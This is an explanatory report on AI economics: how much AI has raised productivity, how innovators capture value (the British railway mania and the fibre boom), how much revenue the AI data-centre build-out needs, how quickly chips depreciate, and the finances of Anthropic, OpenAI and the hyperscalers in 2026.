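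Better data account for a little of the acceleration. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked in every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged. The revision raised estimated average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That increase is about twice the yearly effect executives attributed to AI.

Some of the growth since 2023 may also be a recovery from a weak period. If productivity grew by 2.2% a year from late 2019 and by 2.7% a year from early 2023, it must have grown more slowly between those dates. None of these factors explains the whole acceleration, but all of them could have contributed to it without AI.

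The case that AI is raising productivity is stronger for 2026 than for 2023–25, because businesses now have much better tools. Productivity grew 2.1% in the latest year. If AI already adds the 0.75 points a year that American executives expected, other factors contributed about 1.35 points, close to the overall growth rate for 2006–22. If AI adds nothing, they contributed all 2.1 points, close to the average growth rate since late 2019. One year of national data is not enough to tell which is right. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, which should show sooner whether executives' estimates of AI's effect have risen above 0.29%.

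## How can a useful technology lose its investors money?

Sellers and users share the gains from a technology, and value capture is the share that sellers keep as profit. A very useful technology can still lose its investors money if too many companies sell something similar.

### Who keeps the gain?

Suppose a company spends $300 million developing a service that will last five years. Each year a million customers use it, and it saves each of them $100 and costs $10 per customer to run. The total gain is $90 million a year, however the company and its customers divide it.

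Without competitors, the company can charge almost $100 and earn about $90 million a year, a return of roughly 15%. To earn 8%, it would have to charge about $85.

Suppose three rivals each spend $300 million on a close substitute. If one charges $60, another can take its customers by charging $55. Refusing a sale doesn't recover any of the $300 million, so each company is better off selling at any price above $10 than losing the customer.

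| | One seller | Four sellers, mild competition | Four sellers, price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $40 | $10 |
| Customers' gain per year | $0 | $60 million | $90 million |
| Sellers' income per year, after running costs | $90 million | $30 million | $0 |
| Total invested | $300 million | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Sellers' income over five years | $450 million | $150 million | $0 |

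Besides cutting prices, the four companies have built the same service four times for the same customers. As a result, even if all four charged $100, together they would earn only $450 million on an investment of $1.2 billion. Lower prices would attract more customers, but at $10 no number of customers would repay the investment.

### How much do innovators usually keep?

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated what share of the gains from innovation goes to innovators across the whole economy. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits a company earns from an innovation beyond a normal return on its capital. Profits would jump whenever productivity rose if innovators kept most of the gains, while prices would fall almost as fast as costs if they kept little. Nordhaus derived equations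 for this relationship and applied them to American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001.

The result was that innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains. They started with about 7%, and Nordhaus judged that competition then eroded their profits by about 20% a year. Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year permanently and future money is discounted at 9% a year:

- **Total gain:** $100 ÷ 0.09 ≈ $1,111
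- **Innovator's profit:** $7 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ $24, or 2.2% of the total

The erosion rate is uncertain, but even at 10% a year instead of 20%, the innovator would keep only 3.3% of the gains. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) added estimates for major industries and again concluded that producers kept a tiny fraction of the gains.

Innovators can still earn a good return while keeping only a small share of the gains. The 2.2% comes on top of a normal return on capital, so an innovator who keeps it has earned more than the cost of capital. The total also includes productivity gains that no company could have charged for, such as those from public research. And an average over half a century is weak evidence about a particular industry, especially one that grew up after 2001.

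The estimate is more useful as a warning against assuming that a large benefit to the economy means large profits. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of the 2004 paper, suggests that investors in the dot-com boom may have made this mistake.

### The British railway mania

Britain's first big railway boom, in the 1830s, eventually paid off. Share prices fell, but many of the lines became profitable, and by the early 1840s a few were earning 10% a year. Government bonds paid about 3%, and investors considered 5% a good normal return on shares. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that this experience misled investors in the much larger boom that followed.

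At the end of 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. Parliament authorised another 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Investment peaked in 1847 at £44 million, about 7% of GDP. Companies never built some of the authorised lines, but the network still tripled in seven years:

| | 1843 | 1850 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles open | 2,044 | 6,621 | ×3.2 |
| Capital invested | £67.5 million | £245.8 million | ×3.6 |
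| Yearly revenue | £4.5 million | £12.7 million | ×2.8 |
| Revenue per £100 of capital | £6.70 | £5.20 | −22% |

Campbell and Turner (2015) found in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* that dividends fell from 7.0% of the capital originally invested in 1847 to 2.7% by the end of 1850. By April 1850 share prices had fallen 66% from their peak.

Official projections had put the return on the new lines at about 7%. According to Odlyzko, construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%. None of these errors would have been ruinous alone, but together they reduce a 7% return to about 2.5%:

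7% × 0.65 × (50 ÷ 60) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.5%

That is close to the dividend in 1850 and less than a government bond paid. The trains ran and most companies survived, but the investment earned less than its cost of capital.

Competition was one reason for the low revenue. Campbell and Turner calculated the shortest route between every pair of stations, then removed one section of track at a time to see whether passengers could go another way. Passengers had no alternative on 67% of sections in 1843, but on only 18% of those same sections by 1850. The London and South Western Railway, for example, had a monopoly on the 80-mile journey from London to Southampton in 1843. By 1850 passengers could travel the first 56 miles with the Great Western instead, which made the whole journey only eight miles longer. Between 1843 and 1850 passenger numbers rose 180% but receipts from passengers rose only 109%, so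 the average passenger paid about a quarter less. The new lines also served less populated areas.

Campbell and Turner compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Shareholders might have done best if no company had expanded, but a company that stayed the same size would have lost traffic to rivals that grew. Companies with larger networks earned higher returns in 1850, but this is only weak evidence for the argument because the comparison covers just 17 companies, and the largest may already have owned the best routes.

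Historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko calculates that investors implicitly expected railway revenue of about £60 million a year by the early 1850s, more than 10% of GDP. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million, although the network was smaller than they had expected. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, argues that investors were rational but short-sighted, because share prices correctly reflected near-term changes in dividends but not later ones. Either way, investors misjudged what the railways would earn once the new lines opened.

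Ordinary shareholders lost the most. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that had once reached £120 and were worth £20 by late 1849. Lenders and holders of preference shares, which pay dividends first, mostly did well. So did shareholders of smaller railways that larger companies bought or leased on generous terms.

Railway revenue eventually far exceeded the £60 million that investors had hoped for, reaching £109 million in 1905. But at a required return of 5%, £1 that arrives 50 years late is worth less than 9p received on time.

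In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked three historians of bubbles, including Odlyzko and Turner, about the popular view that some investors lost heavily in the railway mania but Britain got its railways. They were less positive. One reason for doubt is that much of the money paid for duplicate routes. In 1844 a government Railway Board tried to plan an integrated network, but Parliament ignored more than a third of its recommendations. A better-planned network could probably have served passengers about as well for less money.

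### The fibre boom

American telecoms companies made similar mistakes between 1996 and 2001. Odlyzko puts the cost of their new long-distance fibre-optic networks at roughly $100 billion. European mobile operators spent a similar amount on licences for third-generation (3G) networks. That money went to governments, so taxpayers gained much of what shareholders lost.

The fibre companies badly overestimated demand. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 300,000 in five years. It was actually doubling about once a year, which would multiply it by 32 over the same period.

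Supply also grew faster than spending. Digging the trench is a large part of a cable's cost, so companies laid many spare strands of fibre at the same time. New equipment then greatly increased the data each strand could carry. Several companies had connected the same cities, and sending more data through an idle strand cost almost nothing, so they had a strong incentive to cut prices.

FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* names Global Crossing, WorldCom and 360networks among the companies that went bankrupt. Global Crossing reported $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. The following year, a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. Tyco, an American conglomerate, spent billions of dollars on an undersea network and then sold it to an Indian company for $130 million.

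WorldCom overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and some railway companies published misleading accounts in the 1840s. The fraud delayed the discovery of poor returns, but it does not explain why they were poor.

| | British railways | Long-distance fibre |
|---|---|---|
| **First investors** | Share prices fell by about two-thirds, and dividends fell to 2.7%. | Many shareholders lost everything, and lenders lost heavily. |
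| **Users** | They paid lower fares and could transport coal more cheaply. | They got cheap data, which later helped make online video and cloud computing affordable. |
| **Later buyers** | In late 1849 they paid the lowest share prices of the century. | They bought some networks for a small fraction of the construction cost. |

Buying cheaply did not guarantee a profit. Global Crossing, for example, kept losing money for years under its new owner. But fibre lasts for decades, so strands that were useless in 2001 could still carry data in 2010. AI chips lose value much faster, so buyers after an AI crash would get less lasting value from the chips than from the buildings and power connections.

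### Can share prices crash without irrational investors?

Share prices often rise and then fall sharply as a new technology spreads. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, offer an explanation in which investors act rationally on what they know. While a technology is small, investors can protect themselves against its failure by owning shares in many other businesses. Once most of the economy is likely to adopt it, a disappointment would hurt almost every business. Investors can no longer spread that risk, so they demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

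If a company's expected profit stays constant for ever, its share price is that profit divided by the return investors require. In this invented example, expected profit rises throughout, but the price falls at the end:

| Stage | Expected yearly profit per share | Required return | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trials | $2 | 5% | $40 |
| Promising results | $5 | 6% | $83 |
| Wide adoption almost certain | $6 | 12% | $50 |

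Investors could not have predicted the fall, because at the start nobody knew whether the economy would adopt the technology. Historians notice the pattern because they study the technologies that succeeded. Across all of Pástor and Veronesi's simulations, including those in which the technology never spread, investors on average earned the return they expected.

As evidence, Pástor and Veronesi point to the Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies. It quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Its sensitivity to movements in the rest of the market also roughly doubled between 1997 and 2002, as their theory predicts.

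Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found a serious weakness in this theory. In its simplest version, the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely decision from "never" to "now", so risk jumps and prices fall. In the more realistic version, businesses can choose when to adopt, so risk rises gradually and prices keep climbing. Pástor and Veronesi had reported similar results for both versions, but for the more realistic one they showed the ratio of share prices to the companies' book value, which can fall while prices rise.

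The theory also requires expected profits to keep rising while share prices fall. But Gutierrez and Ready found that profits and profit forecasts fell along with share prices in the dot-com crash. For AI companies, profits and share prices were still rising together at the end of 2025.

British railway dividends kept rising until 1847, two years after share prices peaked, which at first seems to fit the rising-risk explanation better. Campbell and Turner attribute the early fall in prices to investors who foresaw that new lines would reduce dividends, and dividends did then collapse. Disappointing profits therefore explain both crashes better than rising risk does. Pástor and Veronesi are still right about hindsight, since a crash alone does not prove that investors were foolish.

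### When do sellers keep large profits?

Search engines and cloud computing, in which businesses rent computing power over the internet, also needed heavy investment, and their leading sellers became very profitable. In 2024 Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on revenue of $107.6 billion. Four conditions help sellers keep profits like these:

| Condition | How it protects profits | Why it may not last |
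|---|---|---|
| **Scale economies** | Google can spread the cost of its search engine over billions of searches, and its large audience attracts advertisers. | Several large sellers may cut prices to fill spare capacity. |
| **Switching costs** | A business that leaves its cloud provider has to move its data and often rewrite software. | New customers can still choose the cheapest seller. |
| **Patents** | Rivals cannot legally copy a new drug. | Patents expire, and drug prices often fall by more than 80% once many copies are on sale. |
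| **Few rivals** | Each seller has less need to cut prices. | High profits attract new competitors. |

Economies of scale do not protect profits on their own. Railways and fibre networks also had high fixed costs and low running costs, so companies serving the same route were tempted to cut prices. But railways kept an effective monopoly on short journeys, where the alternative was usually a long detour. Cloud providers benefit from scale and their customers find it hard to switch, whereas AI labs' customers can often change models easily.

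Google also benefited because few investors saw the potential of search early on. Odlyzko recalls that Yahoo considered search so unimportant that it paid other companies, eventually including Google, to provide it. Until Google sold shares to the public in 2004, it was unclear whether it had a viable business plan. Google therefore faced far less competing investment than a railway company did in 1845, when newspapers were full of advertisements for new lines.

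Even so, Google has had to share its profits. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion, much of it to Apple, to be the default search engine on phones and web browsers. Google became rich by keeping a small share of a very large gain, and users, who pay nothing to search, probably still keep most of it.

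## How much revenue does the AI build-out need?

For every $1 trillion that companies spend on AI data centres, they need about $250 billion a year in revenue, assuming that chips last five years and investors require a 10% return. The people and businesses that use AI would have to pay more than that, perhaps $500 billion a year, because AI labs and app makers have other costs too. Published estimates of the revenue needed range from $600 billion to $6 trillion a year, largely because they cover different amounts of spending.

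### What the companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 forecasts from the four largest spenders, including the updates they gave with their October results. The 2025 figures come from the companies' own reports. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2026, as forecast in January | 2026, as forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 131 | 200 | 220 |
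| Alphabet (Google) | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | About 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| **Total** | **412** | **630–660** | **720–740** |

The October total is 75% to 80% above the 2025 figure. Oracle would add $50 billion to $70 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog. Totals for the same year can differ by tens of billions, depending on which companies they include and whether they count equipment on long leases. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter.

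Early guidance for 2027 did not include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine companies, four of them Chinese, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Alphabet could not easily cut its planned spending, since by the end of September it had signed purchase commitments worth $924 billion.

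### Is this the largest investment boom on record?

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that AI infrastructure in the United States will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, wrote the paper for a September conference at the Brookings Institution.

The table compares this with earlier American booms, whose GDP shares come from Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. The last column is the yearly average multiplied by the number of years.

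| Boom | Period | Average share of GDP per year | Total, as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (projected) | 2025–32 | 3.6% | 29% |
| Railways | 1865–90 | 2.4% | 62% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–73 | 1.6% | 29% |
| Electrification | 1905–25 | 1.1% | 23% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 6% |

Relative to the size of the economy, average yearly spending on AI is 50% higher than it was on the railways. But the railway boom lasted three times as long and cost about twice as much in total. Spending was also higher in its busiest years. The investor Tomasz Tunguz cites an estimate that American railway spending reached 6% of GDP in 1870, and British railway investment reached about 7% in 1847.

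The AI figure is a scenario built from planned projects, many of which have no funding yet. It counts half of the announced capacity that has no completion date, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). The estimate rose from $8.2 trillion in March to $10.3 trillion in September, then fell to nearly $9 trillion in an October version. Neither of the last two versions explains the drop.

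Actual spending is still far below the projected average. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, puts AI-related investment at about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That estimate leaves out power plants and grid connections, which Van Nieuwerburgh's figure includes. Still, if spending in 2025 and 2026 comes to about 1% of GDP each year, it would have to average 4.5% over the other six years to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's figure.

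### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $1 trillion, 60% of it on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings that last twenty. The split is realistic. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre.

The company has to recover the cost of each asset over its life and pay investors a return on whatever it has not yet recovered. The sum is the same as for a mortgage with equal yearly payments:

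yearly income needed = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. If r is 10%, the chips must bring in $158 billion a year and the buildings $47 billion, for a total of $205 billion. About $140 billion of that recovers the original cost, and the rest is the investors' return. If the chips last only three years, they must bring in $241 billion a year, and the total rises to $288 billion.

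The table varies both assumptions, in billions of dollars a year:

| Cost of capital | Chips last six years | Five years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 157 | 177 | 259 |
| 8% | 171 | 191 | 274 |
| 10% | 185 | 205 | 288 |
| 12% | 199 | 220 | 303 |

Running the data centres also costs about $44 billion a year for $1 trillion of equipment and buildings, based on the Bank of Italy economists' figures of $4.5 million to install a single rack and $0.2 million a year to run it. The owner therefore needs revenue of about $250 billion a year if the chips last five years, or $333 billion if they last three.

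Data-centre owners need about $250 billion a year from AI labs and other tenants. A lab also pays researchers and sales staff, so it has to charge its customers more than it pays for computing. If computing makes up half the price of an AI service, users have to spend about $500 billion a year.

The example assumes that every chip starts producing income on the day the company pays for it. If the chips sit idle for a year for lack of electricity and still become obsolete on schedule, the company has only four years to recover their cost, and the income it needs rises from $158 billion to $208 billion a year.

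Each year of new spending adds to the annual revenue needed. A company that invested $1 trillion every year would need $250 billion a year after the first year's investment, $500 billion after the second, and $1.25 trillion after the fifth. This is why the estimates have risen so fast as capex has grown.

### Why do the published estimates differ so much?

The oldest estimate in the table below comes from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The highest comes from the consultancy Bain and appears in Quinn's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (2026). Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) gives Bain's earlier figure, and Brown's *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (2026) gives Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026), the economists Bernstein and Cummings discuss an Economist journalist's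 comparison of several estimates, including their own.

| Estimate | Date | Yearly revenue needed | Spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital | June 2024 | $600 billion | One year's worth of Nvidia chips and the data centres for them |
| Bain | September 2025 | $2 trillion by 2030 | About $500 billion a year |
| JPMorgan | November 2025 | $650 billion, indefinitely | Roughly $5 trillion by 2030 |
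| Van Nieuwerburgh | September 2026 | $3.7 trillion within six years | $10.3 trillion by 2032, United States only |
| Bain | September 2026 | $6 trillion by 2031 | About $1.5 trillion a year |
| Comparison discussed by Bernstein and Cummings | October 2026 | $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion by 2030 | The largest technology companies' AI spending |

Sequoia started from Nvidia's expected sales of about $150 billion a year. It doubled this to cover buildings, energy and other costs, then doubled it again so that the companies selling AI services would keep half their revenue after paying for computing. The result, $600 billion, is the revenue that one year's purchases must generate over their whole life. It becomes a yearly requirement only if companies keep buying at the same rate, and it includes no return for the data centre's owner. After subtracting a generous estimate of AI revenue, Sequoia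 found a gap of $500 billion, up from $125 billion in its previous estimate. The $600 billion figure now looks small as a forecast of how much would be at stake, because four companies alone are spending more than that each year.

JPMorgan calculated that a 10% return on the $5 trillion of AI investment it expected up to 2030 would require $650 billion of revenue a year. At a 10% discount rate, $650 billion a year for ever is worth $6.5 trillion today, so it would repay the $5 trillion only if about three-quarters of it were left after running costs and replacement chips. If chips last five years, the method in the worked example gives $1.25 trillion a year for the same spending. JPMorgan's figure therefore looks too low unless the equipment lasts much longer.

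Bain's estimates look too high as a test of financial failure. In 2025 it said that cloud companies' capex is typically about a quarter of their revenue, so it multiplied expected spending by four. Its 2026 figures have the same ratio. But that ratio describes healthy companies with large software businesses, and doesn't measure the minimum revenue needed to cover the cost of capital. If companies spent $1.5 trillion a year for five years, data-centre owners would need about $1.9 trillion a year by the method above. Users would have to pay about $3.7 trillion a year if computing made up half of the price they paid.

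In 2025, Bain expected AI revenue to fall $800 billion short of the $2 trillion needed. For 2031, it thinks existing uses could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year, according to Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*. New products would have to supply the remaining $4 trillion or more. The shortfall has grown fivefold in a year, mostly because planned spending has tripled.

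Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.7 trillion is about 9% of the GDP expected by then. The scenario has 183 gigawatts of capacity finished by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt. Most of the remaining $2.8 trillion of spending goes to data centres still under construction and earning nothing. By the method above, the finished data centres would need about $1.9 trillion a year. AI sellers would have to collect nearly $4 trillion a year from users to cover that and their other costs, so Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is plausible if it includes those other costs.

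These totals are large compared with the productivity forecasts. The gain in Acemoglu's draft, worth about $225 billion a year, is less than the owners of just $1 trillion of data centres need. If Acemoglu is right, the build-out will depend heavily on sales abroad and on revenue taken from other businesses. Goldman Sachs's 15% gain, worth $4.8 trillion a year, is large enough to benefit both sellers and users, but the economy would not reach it until ten years after AI is in wide use.

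### Does AI revenue have to triple every year?

*AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, September 2026) gives a more detailed estimate for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Bernstein and Cummings work at Stanford's economic policy institute and have argued since 2025 that AI is a financial bubble.

By their count, the six companies have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it. To justify that investment, they would need another $2.4 trillion to $3.8 trillion in revenue over six years. The lower figure would cover the cost of capital, so anything less would count as financial failure. The higher figure would match the return on the companies' existing businesses. Revenue between the two would disappoint shareholders but would not count as failure by this definition.

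According to the source for Peck's (2026) Axios article, *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, AI revenue would have to reach $520 billion to $850 billion next year, three to four and a half times this year's revenue, but would not have to make the same jump again. Using the lower figures, revenue could even fall after that, to an average of about $375 billion a year over the next five years. The article misreads this as a need for revenue to triple or quadruple next year and in every year of the next decade. Tripling every year for ten years would multiply revenue by about 59,000, to many times the output of the whole world.

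The original also has a confusing figure, since it equates the six-year requirement with a 13-fold to 45-fold increase in current AI revenue. Current revenue on these figures is about $180 billion a year, and 13 times that is roughly $2.4 trillion, the lower total for all six years. The 13 therefore seems to compare six years of revenue with one. It can't be the growth in yearly revenue, because the sixth year alone would then bring in the whole $2.4 trillion. Dividing the higher total by current yearly revenue gives 21, so the 45 must depend on some further assumption.

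Future spending raises the required revenue much further. Bernstein and Cummings expect the six companies to invest $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which would require $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion of revenue over ten years, or $1.3 trillion to $1.9 trillion a year on average. The worked example gives a similar figure, about $1.4 trillion a year while all the equipment is in use, so Bernstein and Cummings's calculation is reasonable if the spending forecast is right. But if demand is weak, companies could cancel some of the later projects and would then need less revenue.

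In their October post, Bernstein and Cummings are encouraged that other estimates are close to theirs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of the estimates depend on forecasts of the same companies' spending. They also write that the $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion needed by 2030 is five to six times what companies earn now. That implies current revenue of about $500 billion, nearly three times the September figure, so how much revenue has to grow depends heavily on what counts as AI revenue.

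According to Peck, Goldman Sachs also found in September that hyperscalers' AI revenue was still below what they needed to break even on their capex, but the bank was more optimistic that they would eventually earn a return. The two analyses differ mainly on how fast revenue will grow.

### How long do chips stay useful?

In the worked example, cutting the chips' life from five years to three raises the income needed by $83 billion a year, about twice the effect of raising the cost of capital from 6% to 12%. Much of the argument over AI's finances is therefore about how quickly chips lose their value.

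Around 2020, hyperscalers typically depreciated their servers over three or four years, but most now use five to six. A longer depreciation period raises reported profit, since $600 billion of chips costs $100 billion a year over six years but $200 billion a year over three. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that technology companies were inflating their profits in this way. He wrote that Nvidia's product cycle is only two to three years and that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares.

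Because capex has grown since then, the same calculation would now give a larger number. If 65% of the four companies' 2026 capex goes to equipment, depreciating that equipment over six years instead of three lowers the yearly charge by nearly $80 billion for that year's purchases alone.

Nvidia replied that its customers assumed chip lives of four to six years based on experience, and that its A100 chips from 2020 were still in heavy use. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in the same month that it had renewed a large contract for H100s at a price within 5% of the original. Both companies benefit if chips last a long time. The hyperscalers disagree with each other about how long servers last. In January 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly, while Meta extended the life of most of its servers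 to five and a half years.

Burry's comparison with the product cycle proves little, because a new chip does not make an old one useless. Nvidia's reply is also inconclusive, because a chip can be busy and still earn very little. The fall in H100 rents that Brightman describes suggests that chips lose value much faster than equal yearly depreciation charges allow for. CoreWeave's renewal is evidence against this, though it came before rents reached their lowest level in early 2026 and covered chips that were only a few years old.

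Suppose the $600 billion of chips in the example run for all five years, but the income from them falls by 30% a year. To return 10%, they have to bring in $268 billion in the first year instead of $158 billion, and by the fifth year they bring in only $64 billion. The chips lose $208 billion of their value in the first year, but the accounts record only $120 billion of depreciation, then record too much in the last three years. These errors would largely cancel out for a company that buys the same amount every year. But if a company's capex rises by 75% a year, most of its chips are new, so its reported profits stay too high for as long as the boom lasts.

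On those assumptions, Nvidia's claim that the chips last five years and Burry's claim that profits are overstated would both be true. But the depreciation schedule affects only when the loss of value appears in the accounts, not how much cash the chips bring in. Companies also publish the useful lives they assume, so investors can recalculate profits using different ones.

The chips' later earnings depend on power and software as well as on newer models. If a data centre can't get more electricity, its owner may scrap working chips and install ones that do several times as much with the same power. Better software can extend a chip's life by letting it serve more users. Meta expects to make its AI system, Muse, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But if that also cuts the price of each answer by 90%, a chip will earn more only if people ask for more than ten times as many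 answers.

There is little evidence on how AI chips fare as they age because the boom is so recent. The first large deliveries of H100s were in 2023, and those chips will not be five years old until 2028.

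## Are AI companies on course to earn it?

Anthropic and OpenAI will together earn at least $85 billion from customers in 2026, nearly five times as much as in 2025. By the method in the previous section, users would have to pay about $570 billion a year to justify what the four largest hyperscalers are spending in 2025 and 2026. The comparison is rough because some of the spending has little to do with AI and users also buy AI from other companies. Still, revenue has to grow several times over within the life of the chips to justify the spending.

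### Anthropic

Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company's finances to investors. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. Its operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

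The results for 2026 are much better. The table uses figures from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, in billions of dollars:

| | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | +1.0 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic attributes the latest loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than booking years ahead, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. If the short-term computing had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have broken even.

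Anthropic's net losses look far worse. They were $42 billion in 2025, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, and $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of these losses come from notes that investors can convert into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company. Anthropic has used little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

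In July Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of more than $65 billion, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. It earned only about $35 billion over the twelve months to September, because sales were much lower at the start of that period. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, only slightly above the July figure, so sales probably grew slowly after July. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

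Anthropic also reports revenue gross, which makes its revenue look larger beside that of companies that report it net, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). If a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company that keeps $20, the lab's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $80.

By the day of its listing, Anthropic had committed to pay suppliers $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The commitments run for roughly two decades, but some large payments come early. Leases of Google's chips, for example, will cost about $161 billion over five years.

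Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates from an earlier version of the prospectus that Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion of these contracts. Most of Anthropic's customers, however, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, they had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand fell, Anthropic's revenue would therefore shrink much faster than its costs.

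### OpenAI

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its figures come from leaks and from what it tells investors. The technology writer Ed Zitron obtained its accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 50% more than in the second. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) puts the loss at about $13.5 billion, including staff pay in shares. With that pay included, OpenAI spent $235 for every $100 it earned, while Anthropic spent $103.

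OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 (measured as negative free cash flow), about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 while revenue triples from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow quickly to meet that forecast. It was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局*, an article by 研外之意 about the price war between AI labs. To reach $35 billion for the year, OpenAI needs about $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter, 26% more than in the third. Revenue would then have to grow by about 32% in every quarter of 2027 to reach $105 billion for the year.

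OpenAI's run-rate figures also need to be read with care. In October it reported a run-rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier.

OpenAI has committed to spend $750 billion on computing through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Over five years that would average $150 billion a year, more than the revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2027. It can pay only if its revenue keeps growing quickly after 2027 or if investors keep covering the difference.

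### Hyperscalers

The hyperscalers are in much better financial health, mostly because of their older businesses. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $45.6 billion on revenue of $128.7 billion in 2025, according to the company's annual results. Much of that revenue is unrelated to AI. Bernstein and Cummings's figures imply that six of the largest spenders, including Amazon, currently earn about $180 billion a year from AI.

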